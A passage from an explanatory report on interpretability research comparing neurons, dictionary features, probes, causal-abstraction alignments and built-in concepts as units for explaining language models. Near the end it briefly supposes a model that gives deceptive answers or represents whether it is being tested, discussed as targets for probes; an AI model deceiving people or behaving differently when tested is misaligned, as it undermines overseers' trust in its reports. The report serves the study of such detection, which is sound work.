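|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72–0.74 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also came close to the fully trained one on labelling (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single entry (0.69 against 0.72).

The soft-frozen arrows are much less random than they sound, because they have plenty of room to learn. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random arrows typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But an arrow that starts at r and drifts towards a perpendicular target t can reach 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a similarity of 0.6 with t. The frozen arrows are a fairer test of randomness. They did clearly worse than trained arrows at reconstruction and editing, though they could match them at detecting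 concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders. A design that beat these baselines by a wide margin would be better evidence for dictionaries.

### What an ideal dictionary would look like

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start instead from what a good set of units should do. They require concepts and units to match one to one, with no unused units and only a few active at a time. They call the result a basis of *atomic interpretable units*.

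They then evaluated more than 600 autoencoders, paying special attention to the dominant features, which account for the largest share of total activity. A language model read a feature's description and ranked three passages by how strongly the feature should respond. It got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven designs didn't show it, but higher accuracy on the dominant features would be preferable, since they affect explanations most.

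The dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one dictionary, a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" rarely fired together, but their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Adding either vector to the model's activations had almost the same effect on its predictions. An explanation that mentioned only one of these features would make the effect look specific to "the" or to possessives.

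These findings show that existing dictionaries fall short of the ideal, but they don't rule out reaching it. However, Zhang and Wang measure "one concept per unit" against a set of concepts fixed at a chosen level of detail. Their criteria don't determine whether that set should contain "scientist" or "Einstein", so more than one dictionary could meet them all.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

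Researchers who choose concepts by the task might hope to avoid these problems, since they test each concept by intervention. The theory behind such tests is *causal abstraction*, which treats an algorithm as a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. For the eggs and cubes, an algorithm might find the colour and shape, then combine them into a name. A network implements the algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this as the same counterfactual behaviour.

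To run the test, researchers need to say which part of the network matches which variable. They choose an invertible map φ that rewrites an activation h in new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to the variable. They then take the activation h′ from a second input and proceed as follows:

1. Compute φ(h) and φ(h′).
2. Replace the variable's coordinates in φ(h) with those from φ(h′).
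3. Convert the result back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the answers.

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of input pairs on which the answers agree. The variables are groups of neurons if φ leaves the activation unchanged, and directions or subspaces if φ is a rotation. The alignment search described earlier trains the rotation to maximise this accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a particular alignment between the two.

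### Many algorithms for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes such tests. They used networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

There is more than one way to compute XOR. One algorithm checks for "A or B, but not both". Another checks for "A without B, or B without A". A network can even do both at once:

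h₁ = A + B, h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), h₃ = ReLU(A − B), h₄ = ReLU(B − A),

output = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄).

Suppose we read a network's output as 1 when it is above ¼. Its first pair of neurons adds ½ to the output when exactly one input is 1 and nothing otherwise, and so does its second pair. Either pair alone is therefore enough to detect when exactly one input is 1, but the two pairs use different algorithms.

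Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in their trained network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

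As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Choosing the simplest didn't guarantee a single answer, since several could be equally simple.

There are so many explanations partly because the test is lenient. The network with four neurons above uses both pairs, and a test of completeness would reject either pair as a full explanation, since the network still works without it. Méloux and colleagues suggest a rule like this, which would require researchers to justify whatever they leave out. They also found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, at least up to four, perhaps because the network had less room for redundancy. Large language models perform far more than four tasks, but nobody has shown that this leaves only one explanation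 of their behaviour.

### Any algorithm for any network

Méloux and colleagues mapped variables to neurons. The problem gets worse with a more flexible map φ. An object is "matched" if it is a red cube or a blue egg. Does the eggs-and-cubes network compute whether an object is matched?

The network's activation is (c, s), and the value of "matched" is m = cs, which is +1 for matched objects and −1 for the others. The map φ keeps the first coordinate and reverses the sign of the second whenever the first is negative. It is invertible and turns (c, s) into (c, m). Suppose we copy m from a blue cube, where it is −1, into a red cube. The coordinates become (1, −1), which φ⁻¹ leaves unchanged, and the network outputs "red egg". An algorithm that used colour and "matched" would give the same output, since a red object that isn't matched is an egg. Every other test of this kind also succeeds, so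 the accuracy is 100%. No single direction could pass these tests. Whether the network has a variable for "matched" therefore depends on which maps we allow.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. If any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it, under a few conditions, mainly that different inputs never produce the same activation and that every answer is reachable from every layer. Roughly, because each input has its own activation, the map can assign that activation the value the algorithm would have computed. When the experimenter changes that value, the inverse map can return an activation that leads to the required answer.

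They found that maps like this can also be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and names the other. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly, even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Much of the algorithm must therefore have been in the map and not in the model.

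One remedy is to allow only rotations, as most researchers do. The accuracy of rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would expect if they were detecting something in the model. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Some networks store information nonlinearly, and a rule allowing only rotations would miss it. A second remedy is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

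Even rotations can give misleading results. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers whether an alignment map could make a subject's gender appear to control whether a verb is singular or plural. Gender shouldn't control this, but a map can make it appear to by using an extra neuron that plays no causal role in the model.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron d is +1 for feminine subjects and −1 for masculine ones, but later layers ignore it. Neuron z is always 0 in normal use, but would make the verb plural if it were 1. Take the direction halfway between the two neurons. Copying the component along this direction from a feminine subject to a masculine one adds 1 to both neurons, which changes (d, z) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, although neither sentence normally activates z. People can still use such a direction to change the verb, and Wu and colleagues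 have defended alignment search by arguing that its results remain useful for prediction and control.

These results affect task-chosen concepts as much as dictionaries. A researcher who trains a dictionary chooses its size and penalty, and one who tests a concept chooses an algorithm and a family of maps. In both cases, a different choice might have passed the same tests. Neurons don't require a trained map, but the multiple explanations of XOR were all in terms of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that a purely interventionist account of explanation, such as Woodward's, would not be enough to rule out the unwanted algorithms. One would also need a reason to prefer some maps to others.

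### Other units that work

Sparsity is one such reason, but there are others. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces that vary as independently as possible. Their idea is that many features exclude each other. If the subject of a sentence is "Alice", it can't also be "Bob", so a model can store all the possible subjects in one subspace and keep unrelated information elsewhere.

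Huang and Hahn's method rotates the activations and divides the new coordinates into blocks, each of which spans a subspace. Within each block, it finds every activation's nearest neighbour and adjusts the rotation to bring neighbours closer together. If two blocks still carry much of the same information, it merges them. Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on circuits in GPT-2 Small that other researchers had worked out. They changed one piece of information in the input, patched one subspace at a time, and measured how far the effect was concentrated in a few subspaces. The average concentration score was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation.

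Such subspaces can be compatible with dictionary features. For example, "red" and "blue" could be dictionary features within a subspace for colour. Huang and Hahn compare subspaces to variables and features to the values those variables take.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, published in August, are concerned with order. If a model represented a sentence by adding one arrow per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same activation. They propose that networks pair each word, or *filler*, with a *role* such as subject or object. If f is the filler's list of numbers and r is the role's, their product f ⊗ r is a table containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. The whole activation is then

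W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where W and b convert the sum of the tables into an ordinary activation. For example, let the role of subject be (1, 0) and the role of object be (0, 1). The table for "cats chase dogs" then has the numbers for "cats" in its first column and those for "dogs" in its second. Swapping the nouns swaps the columns.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the activations of several small networks and seven language models. When they replaced a network's activations with the equation's output, its behaviour changed little or not at all. When they edited the roles to move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for words in roles they had never had in the data used to fit it. This is good evidence that the networks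 combine words and roles systematically, which a list of separate features for "cats as subject", "cats as object" and so on would not explain. But the researchers chose the fillers and roles, so other schemes might work as well.

A third proposal is to divide up the weights instead of the activations. One writes a layer's table of weights as a sum of simpler tables,

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ,

and looks for a sum in which each input needs only a few of them. Each part is then a piece of the network's machinery, and together they account for all the weights. In the eggs-and-cubes network, the weights that turn (c, s) into scores split neatly into a part that reads colour and a part that reads shape. They split just as neatly into a part that reads u and a part that reads v, the diagonal axes from the start of the report. For a red cube, v is 0, so the first diagonal part produces all the scores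 by itself.

The same small layer shows how much depends on the criterion:

| Measure (lower is better) | Colour and shape | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Total activity for each object | 2 | 1.41 |
| Parts of the weights needed for each object | 2 | 1 |
| Information that the two coordinates share | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The diagonal coordinates are not independent, because whenever one is nonzero, the other is zero. Sparsity and independence are both reasonable criteria for choosing units, but here sparsity favours the diagonals and independence favours colour and shape.

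### No fact, or a fact not yet found

One could conclude that there is no fact about which units are correct. Méloux and colleagues cite a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. The two descriptions of the eggs-and-cubes layer, by colour and shape or by the diagonals, are equivalent in the same way as long as we consider only that layer.

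But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up would not reveal the difference, but a magnet would. Similarly, if the topic changes in a set of texts whenever the sentiment does, no method could use those texts to separate the model's representations of sentiment and topic. Texts that changed only one might separate them easily. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence identifies a group of explanations that fit it equally well, and that new kinds of intervention can make the group smaller.

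This happened with the Othello model, where closer study of its internals supported describing the pieces as "mine or my opponent's" rather than as black or white. So some sets of units are wrong, even if there isn't one correct set.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same when conditions change. One of their examples is the subspaces that persist across retraining when individual features don't. Another is that models can keep using the same algorithm during training while the components that carry it out change. On this view, a network might have definite units at one level of description and none at a finer one. This fits the present evidence better than the view that a network has a complete list of atomic features or the view that researchers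 can choose units freely.

A version of Méloux and colleagues' count could decide the question, at least for small networks. Researchers would list every set of units that accounts for the whole network, not just for a part that can do the job alone. They would reject any set that wrongly predicted the effect of an intervention or the network's answer to a new input, and would count sets that differ only in order or scale as one. Then they would repeat the count as the network learned more tasks.

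If the number of candidate sets fell to one, and methods based on sparsity, independence and weights all found that same set in larger models, the network would have canonical units, and the task would affect only which of them an explanation mentioned. If the number levelled off above one, the remaining sets would give the same predictions for everything anyone could measure, and researchers could choose between them by convenience. In the original experiments the decline was no longer statistically significant after four tasks, but those experiments used the more lenient test, which any circuit passes if it can perform the task alone.

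## Which units help people predict and change what a model does

Even if a network has no single correct set of units, some units may be more useful than others. People want them for at least four jobs: understanding what a unit stands for, predicting what will happen on a new input, changing the model's behaviour, and finding something nobody expected. A unit can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a feature that activates only on harmful requests is easy to understand, but it is a poor way to detect them if it stays inactive on half of them.

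### Recognising what a unit responds to

Bricken and colleagues relied on a single rater when they compared neurons with dictionary features in a small language model. Colin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They recruited 481 people online and analysed the answers of the 392 who completed the task successfully.

Each participant saw either neurons or dictionary entries. For each unit, the right side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate it, and the left showed nine contrasting images. The participant then chose which of two further images shared a pattern with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time.

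The experimenters tested 80 neurons from each classifier and matched each one with a dictionary entry. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, fitted a ten-entry dictionary to the layer's activations on those images, and chose the entry that was most often the strongest. They used non-negative matrix factorisation rather than a sparse autoencoder. The factorisation approximates activations as sums of patterns without negative numbers.

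In the first experiment, participants could sometimes answer from the subject of the images alone, for example by noticing that the pattern had nothing to do with monkeys. The other two experiments reduced this problem by choosing contrasting images from the same or related categories.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary entries |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original contrasting images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
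| ResNet50, contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The differences are larger than they look, because guessing alone gives 50%. If participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, then in the second experiment they recognised it about 70% of the time for dictionary entries and 52% for neurons. Dictionary entries also became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no clear trend. The dictionary entries influenced the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did, so the patterns people recognised were ones the classifiers used.

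The choice of unit changed which classifier seemed easier to understand. ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 when participants saw dictionary entries, but the two scored about the same when participants saw neurons.

This is the best evidence from human participants that dictionaries give more understandable units. However, each small dictionary was fitted to the images that most strongly activated one neuron, so the result may not hold for a large dictionary trained on everything a model processes. The result may also not extend from image classifiers to language models, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as interpretable as dictionary units, at least at their strongest activations.

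### Predicting when a feature will be active

People label a feature by reading passages that activate it, so they don't see similar passages on which it stays inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common such passages are in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the fraction of the new passages that activate it.

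The instructions left out the feature's label because, if a feature is inactive on text written to fit its label, the test can't show whether the feature is unreliable or the label is wrong. In early trials, adding automatically generated labels made the new text less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

Most of the features tested from a dictionary of about a million entries for Gemma 2 2B were reliable. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the failures were due to flaws in the new passages, human judges compared some of the passages that did not activate the feature with the original examples. They rated 79% of these passages "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that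 did activate it.

So about 6% of the features that looked easy to interpret would miss at least half of the cases a person would expect them to cover. The true share could be higher or lower, because Tian and colleagues could test only features that were fairly common and still responded to shortened passages. In the largest dictionaries, these two requirements excluded 79% of features.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 entries to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Smaller dictionaries of seven different designs showed the same trend. One likely cause is absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a general one. A larger dictionary captures more of what is in the activations, but an explanation that relies on any one of its features is a little less dependable.

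Nobody has yet run this test on neurons, so it doesn't show which unit is more predictable. The closest result for neurons comes from an easier test by Tigges and colleagues.

### Detecting a concept chosen in advance

People often already know which concept they want to detect from the model's activations. The obvious alternative to a dictionary is then a linear probe, which learns a direction for that one concept. Probing is therefore an example of the approach of choosing concepts by the task.

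Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built from dictionary features with probes that used the original activations of Gemma 2 9B. They tested both on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. To build a probe from a dictionary, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a classifier on those features alone.

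There was good reason to expect the dictionary to help. Someone with only ten labelled examples can easily fit a direction that works on them by chance. If the dictionary already contains a feature for basketball, the classifier has much less to learn.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding dictionary probes would help a practitioner who trains several kinds of probe and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of data, the practitioner would choose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result would be slightly worse than without dictionary probes. An extra option can lower the average because the probe that does best on validation data is sometimes not the best on new data.

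The dictionary probes also gave no average advantage when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or introduced random errors into up to half of the training examples. They often did worse than ordinary probes on inputs unlike the training data, such as text in a different language or text with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters.

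One of these tests does show an advantage of readable units. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance using only their labels. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the probe's score on unfamiliar text by 0.024, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary probe can't be edited this way because it has no labelled parts to remove.

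### The direction that detects may not be the one that steers

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of dictionary features and had a language model write examples with and without each concept. The detection test included hard cases in which a related word appears with a different meaning.

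To test steering, they strengthened a concept's direction while the model answered an unrelated request. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the request.

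| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference in means is the average activation on examples with the concept minus the average on examples without it. It beat dictionary features at both detecting concepts and steering the model. Much of the dictionary features' weakness at detection came from poor labels, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so even the higher score is not very impressive. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

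The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and the worst in the table for steering. To see how this can happen, suppose two neurons have the values (s + n, n), where s is 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated information that averages zero. Subtracting the second value from the first gives exactly s, so the best detector uses the direction (1, −1). But when a text changes from another topic to dogs, the activation moves by (1, 0) on average, which is the difference in means.

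Suppose later layers also compute s by subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's, and read n from the second neuron. Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises s by 1 and leaves n unchanged. Adding (1, −1) raises s by 2 but also lowers n by 1, even though n has nothing to do with dogs.

Wu and colleagues designed the direction in the second row of the table to avoid this conflict. Their method measures how far each token's activation extends along the direction, then adds the direction in proportion to the largest measurements. They train the direction so that adding it makes example responses containing the concept more likely. Such a direction can detect a concept almost as well as a probe and steer the model far better, so a unit's usefulness depends heavily on what people optimised it to do.

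### Better features, and the advantage of prompting

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair to dictionaries. They labelled features with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched the tag "baseball", for example, if it was active on most posts about baseball and few others. They discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature.

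With these features, steering came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights, but still trailed prompting. Good dictionary features can evidently steer well, but Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches, so their result doesn't show how often a dictionary has a good feature for the concept someone needs.

Combinations of neurons, such as those Shafran and colleagues used for steering, are also competitive with other units. Occasionally a single neuron is too, such as the "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues found.

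Prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train language models to follow instructions. It is the better choice for someone who just wants a poem about baseball. But a prompt gives no information about what happens inside the model, so it can't replace an intervention for testing an explanation.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, accept most of the negative results but argue that they come from the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the experimenter already has a concept in mind. A dictionary is more useful when the experimenter is looking for unknown concepts, because it offers a list of candidates.

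Researchers trained a dictionary on numerical representations of news headlines and looked for features that predict how much readers engage with a headline. They did the same with speeches in the US Congress to find concepts that predict a speaker's party. Dictionaries trained on such texts have features for protests, for example, and for criticism of Congress for failing to act. Researchers at Anthropic also used features to study what Claude 3.5 Haiku represents when it does addition or has just written the first line of a poem.

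The work on headlines and speeches is weaker evidence about how to explain models. That a concept predicts which headlines people click on is a fact about headlines and readers, and the language model may not use that concept. The work on Claude is more relevant because researchers tested the features' effects inside the model. Peng and colleagues also wrote the earlier study of headlines and speeches, so the two are not independent.

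Some results from Kantamneni and colleagues count against the argument. They used dictionary features to look for misleading correlations and wrong labels in datasets, problems that nobody specifies in advance. The features revealed some, but improved versions of simpler methods found similar ones. This doesn't refute the case for discovery, since a dataset has fewer places to look than a model, but it does show that surprising findings should be compared with simple methods, just as steering results should.

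Discovery and control can also be separate steps. Researchers might use a dictionary to discover that a model represents whether someone is testing it. They could then collect examples in which the model is and isn't being tested, and fit a direction to them. The comparisons suggest that this direction would be a better detector than the original feature.

### Building the units into the model

One could train a model to use units that people have chosen, instead of looking for useful units in a finished model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It generates text by filling in blocks of masked tokens and has a library of 33,732 named concepts.

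To create the library, they had a language model tag 44 million pieces of text by topic, style and purpose. This produced about 14 million different tags. They grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labelled the training data with the resulting concepts.

Just before Steerling-8B chooses its output, a concept module splits the final activation h into three parts:

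h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, and u is a similar sum for about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The remainder, ε, is what those sums leave out. The score for each possible token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it also splits exactly into contributions from each concept and the remainder.

The split would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing, because ε would then contain all of h. Training therefore has to discourage the model from relying on ε, partly by randomly removing it. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the contributions to a token's score on average, but this figure combines named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contributed 12.5%, unnamed concepts 75% and the remainder 12.5%, the concepts' share would be 87.5%, but people could read only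 12.5% of the explanation.

A small human study tested the names. For 100 concepts, people saw the words most strongly associated with each concept and wrote their own name for it. They judged the words to be a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. In a second round, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, and nobody rated their own names. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names taken from related concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

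This is good evidence that many of the names make sense. It doesn't show that the model's direction for "sports" represents only sports, because the words came from labelled texts rather than from the model. A separate test used a language model to compare each name with the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

The loss in performance is hard to isolate. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about a tenth below the average for six open models of similar size, whose scores ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, about a quarter below the average for five other models, whose scores ranged from 27.9% to 55.4%. But the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and their training data also differed.

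Smaller experiments give a fairer comparison because the researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without the concept module. Models with the module performed slightly worse, but the gap did not grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder.

Building concepts into the model did not automatically make it easy to steer. In the first attempts to strengthen concepts, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the intervention. Steering added the requested concept more often than prompting did, but the text was worse, so prompting had the better overall score, 1.156 against 1.020 out of 2. After the model was trained to respond to such interventions, the steering score rose to 1.148.

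Steerling-8B's concepts are the clearest case of units built into a model, but they explain only the last step. The layers before the concept module are those of an ordinary neural network, so the module can show that "sports" contributed to a word but not how the model detected that the text was about sports.

### Practical results or full understanding

Researchers draw different conclusions from these comparisons about how to study models. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if dictionaries improve our understanding, they should help with "a real, hard-to-fake model control or explainability task". One of them, Neel Nanda, leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Peng and colleagues, that team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority in response to the negative results. In December 2025, the team explained its broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision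 for Interpretability*. Instead of aiming mainly to reverse-engineer whole networks, it would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first.

Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's dictionary at OpenAI, replied the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to fully understand how neural networks work, and sees progress because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match the network more faithfully. If Cammarata is right that most neurons already have one main function, full understanding is more realistic than it seemed when researchers thought neurons were hopelessly mixed.

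Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs complain that researchers on both sides study finished models "as if training were a law of nature", when they could change the training instead. They don't promise full understanding either, only reliable answers to particular questions about an output.

The pragmatic approach has the better record on tasks that people can specify and score, but benchmarks test a method only on the cases people included. A probe for deception could pass every available test and still fail on a kind of deception missing from the examples. Knowing how the model produces deceptive answers might reveal that gap, but nobody has explained more than small parts of a large language model in such detail. Until then, nobody can show that the ambitious approach's explanations would catch what the probe misses.

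### Choosing a unit for the job

No unit wins at everything, and for some jobs the evidence is thin.

| Job | Best choice on present evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise what a unit responds to | Dictionary entries | The large human study used only image classifiers |
| Predict when a unit will be active | No clear winner | Nobody has given neurons and dictionary features the same test |
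| Detect a known concept | A direction fitted to labelled examples | It may fail on cases unlike the examples |
| Change what the model writes | Prompting or fine-tuning; among internal units, a direction trained for steering | Success at steering doesn't show how the model normally works |
| Find an unexpected concept | Dictionary features | Simpler methods sometimes find the same things |

Single neurons don't rank first in any row, but they are often good enough to try before training anything, as the small circuit for verb agreement showed.

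Concepts chosen for a task do best when someone can name them and collect examples of them. Their salience is also easiest to measure in those cases. None of these comparisons measured versatility. For example, each of the 113 detection tasks had its own probe, and nobody tested whether a small set of directions could serve many of the tasks.

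## Language models, chess engines and the reach of human concepts

People can name only the concepts they have, which limits any approach that chooses concepts based on the task. This may not be much of a limit for a language model, because it learned mostly from text that people wrote.

### Why a model of human text might use human concepts

Suppose a language model has to predict the next word of a film review. The word depends on the reviewer's opinion of the film, which we can call z. If nothing else in the text so far matters, the best possible prediction is

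P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(z | text so far) × P(next word | z),

where the sum runs over the possible opinions. Say the text so far makes it 90% likely that the reviewer liked the film, and the next word is "great" in 20% of favourable reviews and 1% of unfavourable ones. The model should then give "great" a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 18%. Working out the reviewer's opinion is an efficient way to get this number, since the same opinion helps to predict many other words. The concepts that guided the writers are therefore good candidates for units of explanation.

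*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) suggests that researchers could keep finding human concepts in networks because those networks were trained only on data that people produced. Image classifiers also had to sort pictures into categories that people chose.

But the formula defines a good prediction without specifying how to compute it. A model could also reach 18% from statistics about which words tend to occur together, without any variable for the reviewer's opinion. The small network that adds numbers on a clock face learned a task that children can do, but it does the task partly by approximating an integral. Predicting text is also a different task from writing it. A punctuation habit that a writer never thinks about may help a model guess who is writing, and so what comes next.

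The philosopher Timo Freiesleben doubts that networks have to learn human concepts. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), he considers a network that tells sweaters from shoes. The network could use their shapes, or cues that people also notice, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters that people don't rely on, or a background that happens to be common in the sweater photographs. Any of these might work on the available data.

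The evidence that neural networks use human concepts is mixed. Engineers often reuse parts of a trained image classifier for a new task, which would fail if the classifier had learned only quirks of its first dataset. Researchers have found directions in a classifier's activations that correspond to human concepts, and shown that moving an activation along them changes the classifier's answer. One classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines.

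Adding noise too faint for people to see can make a classifier label a photo of a panda as a gibbon. Ilyas and colleagues argued that such errors come from patterns that people don't use but that predict the right category in ordinary images. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that more of the useful ones are non-human.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, which take pixels as input. The argument from human activity is stronger for language models, because their input is words, which already reflect distinctions people make.

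### Do capable networks converge on the same concepts?

Some researchers expect non-human concepts to become less of a problem as networks improve. They conjecture that large enough networks all develop the same concepts, perhaps only if they share a task or an environment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the universality of learned concepts in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

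One argument for it comes from the philosophy of science, where some hold that the success of physics would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the success of neural networks would likewise be a miracle if their representations didn't roughly correspond to things in the world. On this view, networks should all approach the same structure as they get better at prediction. Even if this is right, they would end up with our concepts only if ours also follow the world's structure at the same level of detail.

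The best-known version of the conjecture is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Much of the evidence for it comes from comparing which inputs two models represent as similar. Researchers give both models the same inputs, list the ones whose activations in each model are closest to those for a particular input, such as a photograph of a beagle, and count how many are on both lists. If each list has five entries and three are the same, the overlap is 0.6. Overlap tends to be higher between more capable models.

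*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this trend. Researchers often compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, so a larger model can score higher partly by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how high the scores go when the inputs are shuffled, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) describes. After this correction, models still agreed more about which inputs are neighbours as they grew, but most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove such a trend when researchers apply it to the best match across layers. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge in their overall geometry.

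*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. What they converge to matters more for choosing units, because two models could represent the same photographs as similar and still divide them by concepts that no person uses. Models trained on human text and photographs could also converge because their training data came from the same people.

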